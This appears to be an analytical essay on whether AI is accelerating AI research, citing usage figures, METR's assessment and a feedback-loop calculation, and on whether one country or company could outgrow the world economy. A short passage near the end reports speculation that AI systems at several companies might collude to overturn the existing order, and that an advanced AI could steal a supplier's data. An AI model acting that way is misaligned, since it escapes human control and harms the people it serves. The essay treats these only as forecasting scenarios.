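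### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is doing a rapidly growing amount of its developers' work, according to their own figures. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026), and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

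These figures measure how much AI the researchers use. Finding out whether research is faster requires looking at its output. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, and that the company's September report on the Claude Opus 5.5 model estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. As of September, then, the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace.

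*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report whose central estimate was just below two. The company considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

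The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

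METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI. AI would then have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

METR gives two reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Readers also can't examine most of the important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published report. An Anthropic co-founder, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped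 others go faster. Even if that is true, the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

A direct test published in July found much less. METR used a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made only small contributions, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The task was harder than most research tasks because experts had already worked on it for months, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

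### How strong the feedback has to be

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that AI progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Judging whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore requires estimating how strongly AI improvements contribute to further improvements.

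Cunningham and colleagues do this by following one improvement around it. A better model makes research more productive, more research makes the algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better model. The loop sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing, if each trip around it returns more than it started with:

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

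The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency improves when research effort rises by 1%. The estimate uses a return of 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is the gain in the capabilities index from better algorithms. It is estimated from the effect of extra training computation, assuming that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the index as much as doubling the computation. The result is 6.5 points for each one-unit rise in the natural log of efficiency, so a 10% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.6 of a point.

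Nobody has properly measured the middle term. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to raise the productivity of the whole research effort by more than about 15%.

To see how close AI is to that threshold, the researchers used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. The researchers therefore judge that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to reach the threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger.

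At 9%, one extra point from outside the loop leads to another 0.56 of a point, then another 0.32, and so on, with the total approaching 2.3 points. In the same model, capabilities would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, and would stay at that pace for as long as staff and computing grew steadily. A loop below the threshold could therefore produce the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR found, so that finding isn't evidence of a runaway.

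The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. A fourfold gain is probably too high, since it is self-reported and covers engineers' own tasks, whereas research also depends on computing for experiments. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be only 4% a point. But in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which their 9% already exceeds.

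An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model in October felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling would pass the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher. METR rightly regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's speed isn't the same as the company's.

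Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. If software already runs at half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on parts of the work where AI helps less. But the calculation leaves out a slower loop that is already operating, in which developers spend revenue from better models on more chips.

### Effects on output

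Even if the research loop became self-sustaining, it might mostly improve skills that matter to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first than the broad ones that raise economic output. A system can practise programming and mathematics quickly because the results are easy to check, but much other work is harder to check.

In software, AI has already increased activity much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. The bottleneck is probably that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. Some of the extra activity may also be work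 that wasn't worth doing when people had to do it themselves. Downloads didn't rise to match the releases, which suggests that even 30% overstates the gain to users.

Across the economy, the measured effects are smaller still. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives (cited in Cunningham and colleagues), and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

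Those expectations are hard to reconcile with continued tripling. After three years of tripling, the two developers' revenue would be about $2.9 trillion, or more than 2% of world output. If firms' output were only 0.8% higher, most of that revenue would have to replace other spending. The executives could be too cautious, as people often are about fast growth from a small base, or the tripling could stop.

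World output is still growing at a little over 3% a year, but this is almost no evidence about whether AI is a new growth mode. The two developers' revenue is only 0.09% of the economy, so tripling it in a year would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth, even if every dollar were new output. On the same generous assumption, continued tripling would add a full percentage point in the year from spring 2028 to spring 2029. If AI revenue does keep tripling until then and world growth still hasn't changed, the most likely explanation will be that spending on AI is mostly replacing spending in other sectors.

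## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

Machine labour could produce most of the world's income without any one owner receiving more than a small part of it. Farming fed most people for thousands of years, but its output belonged to millions of households and landlords. If 70% of world income came from machines and one country owned a quarter of them, its machines would produce 17.5% of world income, a smaller share than the American economy produces today.

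The machines could belong to many owners or mostly to one country or company, or AI systems could act for themselves. Machine labour only has to outgrow human labour to take over, but for one owner to do so, its output has to outgrow that of everyone else who has similar machines.

### How a lead could widen

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares stay fixed. But if growth is faster than exponential, the larger economy grows faster and its share rises. Davidson expects such growth once AI can do both mental and physical work, because countries can then use output to produce more labour.

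Suppose that two blocs produce 60% and 40% of world output and share neither goods nor ideas. Both follow the same growth equation, with the scale exponent B at 0.55. The time until the equation reaches infinity is proportional to 1 / size^B, so the larger bloc needs

(40/60)^0.55 ≈ 0.80

or 80% of the smaller bloc's time. The table assumes that the smaller bloc would take 100 years and the larger one 80.

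| Year | Growth of the larger bloc | Growth of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% a year | 1.8% a year | 60% |
| 40 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 60 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 78% |
| 70 | 18% | 6.1% | 88% |
| 75 | 36% | 7.3% | 95% |
| 78 | 91% | 8.3% | 99% |

The larger bloc gains only eight percentage points in the first 40 years, and its share doesn't reach 90% until the bloc is growing by about 20% a year. If something capped growth at 9% a year in both blocs, the larger bloc's share would level off at 86%.

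The smaller bloc follows the same path throughout, 20 years behind. Its distance behind in output grows only because the leader fits more and more doublings into those 20 years:

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(years ahead / doubling time)

In Forethought's example, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country. The next table compares that lead with a six-month lead, which is closer to what people usually imagine for AI.

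| Output doubles every | Leader's share if 14 years ahead | Leader's share if six months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | 60% | 50.4% |
| 5 years | 87% | 52% |
| 2 years | 99% | 54% |
| 1 year | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 3 months | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1 month | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A lead of a few months in AI would thus produce a dominant economy only if the economy itself doubled every few months.

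### Trade and copying

Unlike the two blocs in the example, real countries aren't isolated. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He notes that the United States and its allies together already produce that much.

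Members of such a bloc might worry that they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Cutting off trade would also reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country without access to them would have to work out how to build its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave shares unchanged. This assumption favours the leader. If the larger bloc's output fell to a third and the smaller bloc's only to a half, a 60–40 lead would disappear. Gradual separation would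 reduce output less, and a country whose output doubled every year might accept a short setback.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can study its products, hire away its staff or train their own AI on its AI's output. For example, the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. To prevent such copying, a government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make.

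Those sales would be very valuable, because AI is most useful in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson's example is American AI that tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The new robots and the next generation they built would both be in Germany.

Even partial copying greatly limits how much the larger bloc's share rises in the two-bloc example. Suppose each bloc can use half of the other's ideas, so its growth depends on its own output plus half of the other's. By the time the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is about 71%, compared with 93% without copying. If each could use all of the other's ideas, the larger bloc's share would stay at 60%.

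Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies together extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

His essay deliberately leaves out military intervention, which seems to me a large omission. In the two-bloc example, the smaller bloc still produces almost a third of the world's output after 40 years. By then the trend would be obvious, so the smaller bloc would have both a reason to intervene and the means. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a common view that coalitions would form against a front-runner for this reason, although he argues against relying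 on it.

### How far Britain and the West got ahead

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test, because one country had a clear head start. The shares in the table come from Angus Maddison's output estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* The "offshoots" are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Year | Britain | United States | Western Europe and offshoots | China |
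| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 18% | 25% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 23% | 22% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 26% | 33% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 8.9% | 44% | 17% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 19% | 55% | 9% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 27% | 57% | 4% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 22% | 46% | 11% |

Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures for the years before 1870 contain a good deal of guesswork. The rise in Britain's share is therefore less certain than its later fall.

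Britain's share of world output peaked at about 9%, far short of a majority, and then other countries industrialised. From 1820 to 1870, Britain's output grew by 2.0% a year and the world's by 0.9%. From 1870 to 1913, Britain's grew by 1.9% a year, the world's by 2.1% and the United States' by 3.9%. Britain lost its lead in growth mainly because other countries sped up, even though England had banned machinery exports for decades.

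In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson uses Britain to argue that the leader in AI might pass the 50% threshold. He says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But he measures that rise from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before industrialisation. Between 1700 and 1870, British output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 3.4-fold. The same increase would take the United States from a quarter of world output to 53%.

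The West as a group produced more than half of world output in 1913 and 1950, then lost share as countries such as Japan and China adopted existing technology. This is an imperfect test of Davidson's argument, because Western countries fought two world wars against each other, sold machinery to the rest of the world and made no joint attempt to keep their methods secret. Their growth also stopped accelerating, and accelerating growth is the main thing that widens a lead in his model. Still, producing more than half of the world's output didn't by itself make them a single actor or keep them ahead.

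### Claiming new resources

About two-thirds of the West's gain in share of world output between 1820 and 1913 came from its offshoots, whose share rose from 2% to 22%. This came mainly from population growth rather than higher income per person. According to OECD's *The World Economy*, the offshoots' population rose 35-fold between 1820 and 2001, while Western Europe's rose less than threefold. Income per person rose about 22-fold in the offshoots and 16-fold in Western Europe. Most of the difference in growth came from settlers who filled land that they or their governments had taken from the people living there.

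Davidson's second argument is a future version of this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. Whether a country could increase its share of world output this way depends on how countries divide the new resources. A country with 60% of world output would keep the same share if it could claim only 60% of them, but even a modest lead could become overwhelming if the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

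Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once it approaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, the others could copy its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

That assumes the country keeps control of what it claims. Britain founded colonies in North America and lost most of them before it industrialised, and by 1913 the United States produced 2.3 times as much as Britain.

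### One company

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals do, then buying most of the world's AI chips. By then AI would do nearly all mental work, so the company would control nearly all of it, but it would still need factories, robots and other physical equipment.

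The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. To pass the rest of the world in that time, its equipment would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year when AI first became able to do all human work. At that pace, the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if the estimate began after AI had rapidly improved its own software. He still considers the outcome unlikely, because the company would have to avoid antitrust action and nationalisation while becoming an obvious threat to its own government.

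A company does have one advantage over a country, which is coordination. Its managers can refuse a sale that would help a rival catch up, whereas a government has to restrain many companies that each want to make such sales.

### Can one project out-innovate everyone else?

The company scenario is part of an older dispute about whether growth can come mainly from one place. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's account of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a much better design for an AI system. The system then improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone.

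Hanson doubts this because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, each with its own methods and tools. A project would have to improve thousands of them faster than the rest of the world, which is also trying to improve them and can buy each improvement from whoever makes it. He points out that industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, which no medieval blacksmith could have made alone. A project that kept its discoveries secret would also give up the revenue from selling them. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argues more generally that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour and are unlikely to abandon it soon.

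In a related model, Magnus Vinding distinguishes individual mental ability from the broader ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, infrastructure and other people. People can do far more together than they could 20,000 years ago, though human brains have hardly changed since then and some early groups may have had larger ones. Vinding infers that mental ability is one bottleneck among many, and he expects growth to continue roughly on its present trend even if AI surpasses people at every mental task.

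The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks because individual ability stayed about the same, so we can't learn from history what would happen if it rose. Hanson accepts only half of Vinding's conclusion. He expects growth to be spread across the economy, but he thinks it could become extremely fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a short lead could be decisive. In comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argues that if AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, human engineers elsewhere would need months or years to copy each product, and by then it would be obsolete. A six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. He thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

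Davidson replies that the followers would also have AI, either their own slightly older systems or the leader's, which its companies would be eager to sell. Once software stopped improving so quickly, the followers' AI would catch up while there was still time to build factories. The two agree that a leader could outgrow the world if it acquired more than half of all useful physical capital before the followers' AI caught up. They disagree about how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson's position looks stronger if physical capital doubles once a year, because a six-month lead would then give the leader 59% of the combined output of two otherwise equal countries. Kokotajlo's position looks stronger if physical capital doubles every month.

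They also disagree about suppliers. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from the leader, and if refused, wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could get around this by buying the company, hiring its staff or stealing its data.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo had earlier explained that his own case for lasting leads confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project is 90 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 30 a year, the rival is three years behind. If public research raises the rival's pace to 300 ideas a year, the same 90-idea lead amounts to less than four months. A project that makes only a small part of the world's discoveries will therefore tend to lose its time lead as progress speeds up. To keep that lead, the project has to produce much of the acceleration itself and keep the results secret.

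On the available evidence, no AI company is close to out-innovating the rest of the world. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement has about doubled, which is far from enough. That estimate is also weak evidence about what a company could do after fully automating its research, which is the situation Kokotajlo has in mind.

### Producing most output and deciding what it is for

An actor can control far more of the economy than it produces. In 1870, Britain produced 9% of world output and governed India, which produced 12%. Kokotajlo observes that small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagines a company that takes over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of war. He also imagines AI systems at several companies joining together to overturn the existing order. These systems might own nothing and still decide what the machines did, while thousands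 of shareholders remained the owners in the statistics.

A country could produce 90% of the world's output without any single person or group deciding what most of it was for, because competing companies and their customers would make those choices separately. Its government could tax the output and pass laws about it, but might be unable to stop its companies from selling technology to rivals.

Davidson's example of a robot factory in Germany shows that the country where output is counted may not control its production. National accounts would credit the factory's output to Germany, and the German government could tax it. But if the factory can't run without an American company's AI, that company could stop production by withdrawing its service. Even if Germany seized the building and the robots, it would still need someone to run them.
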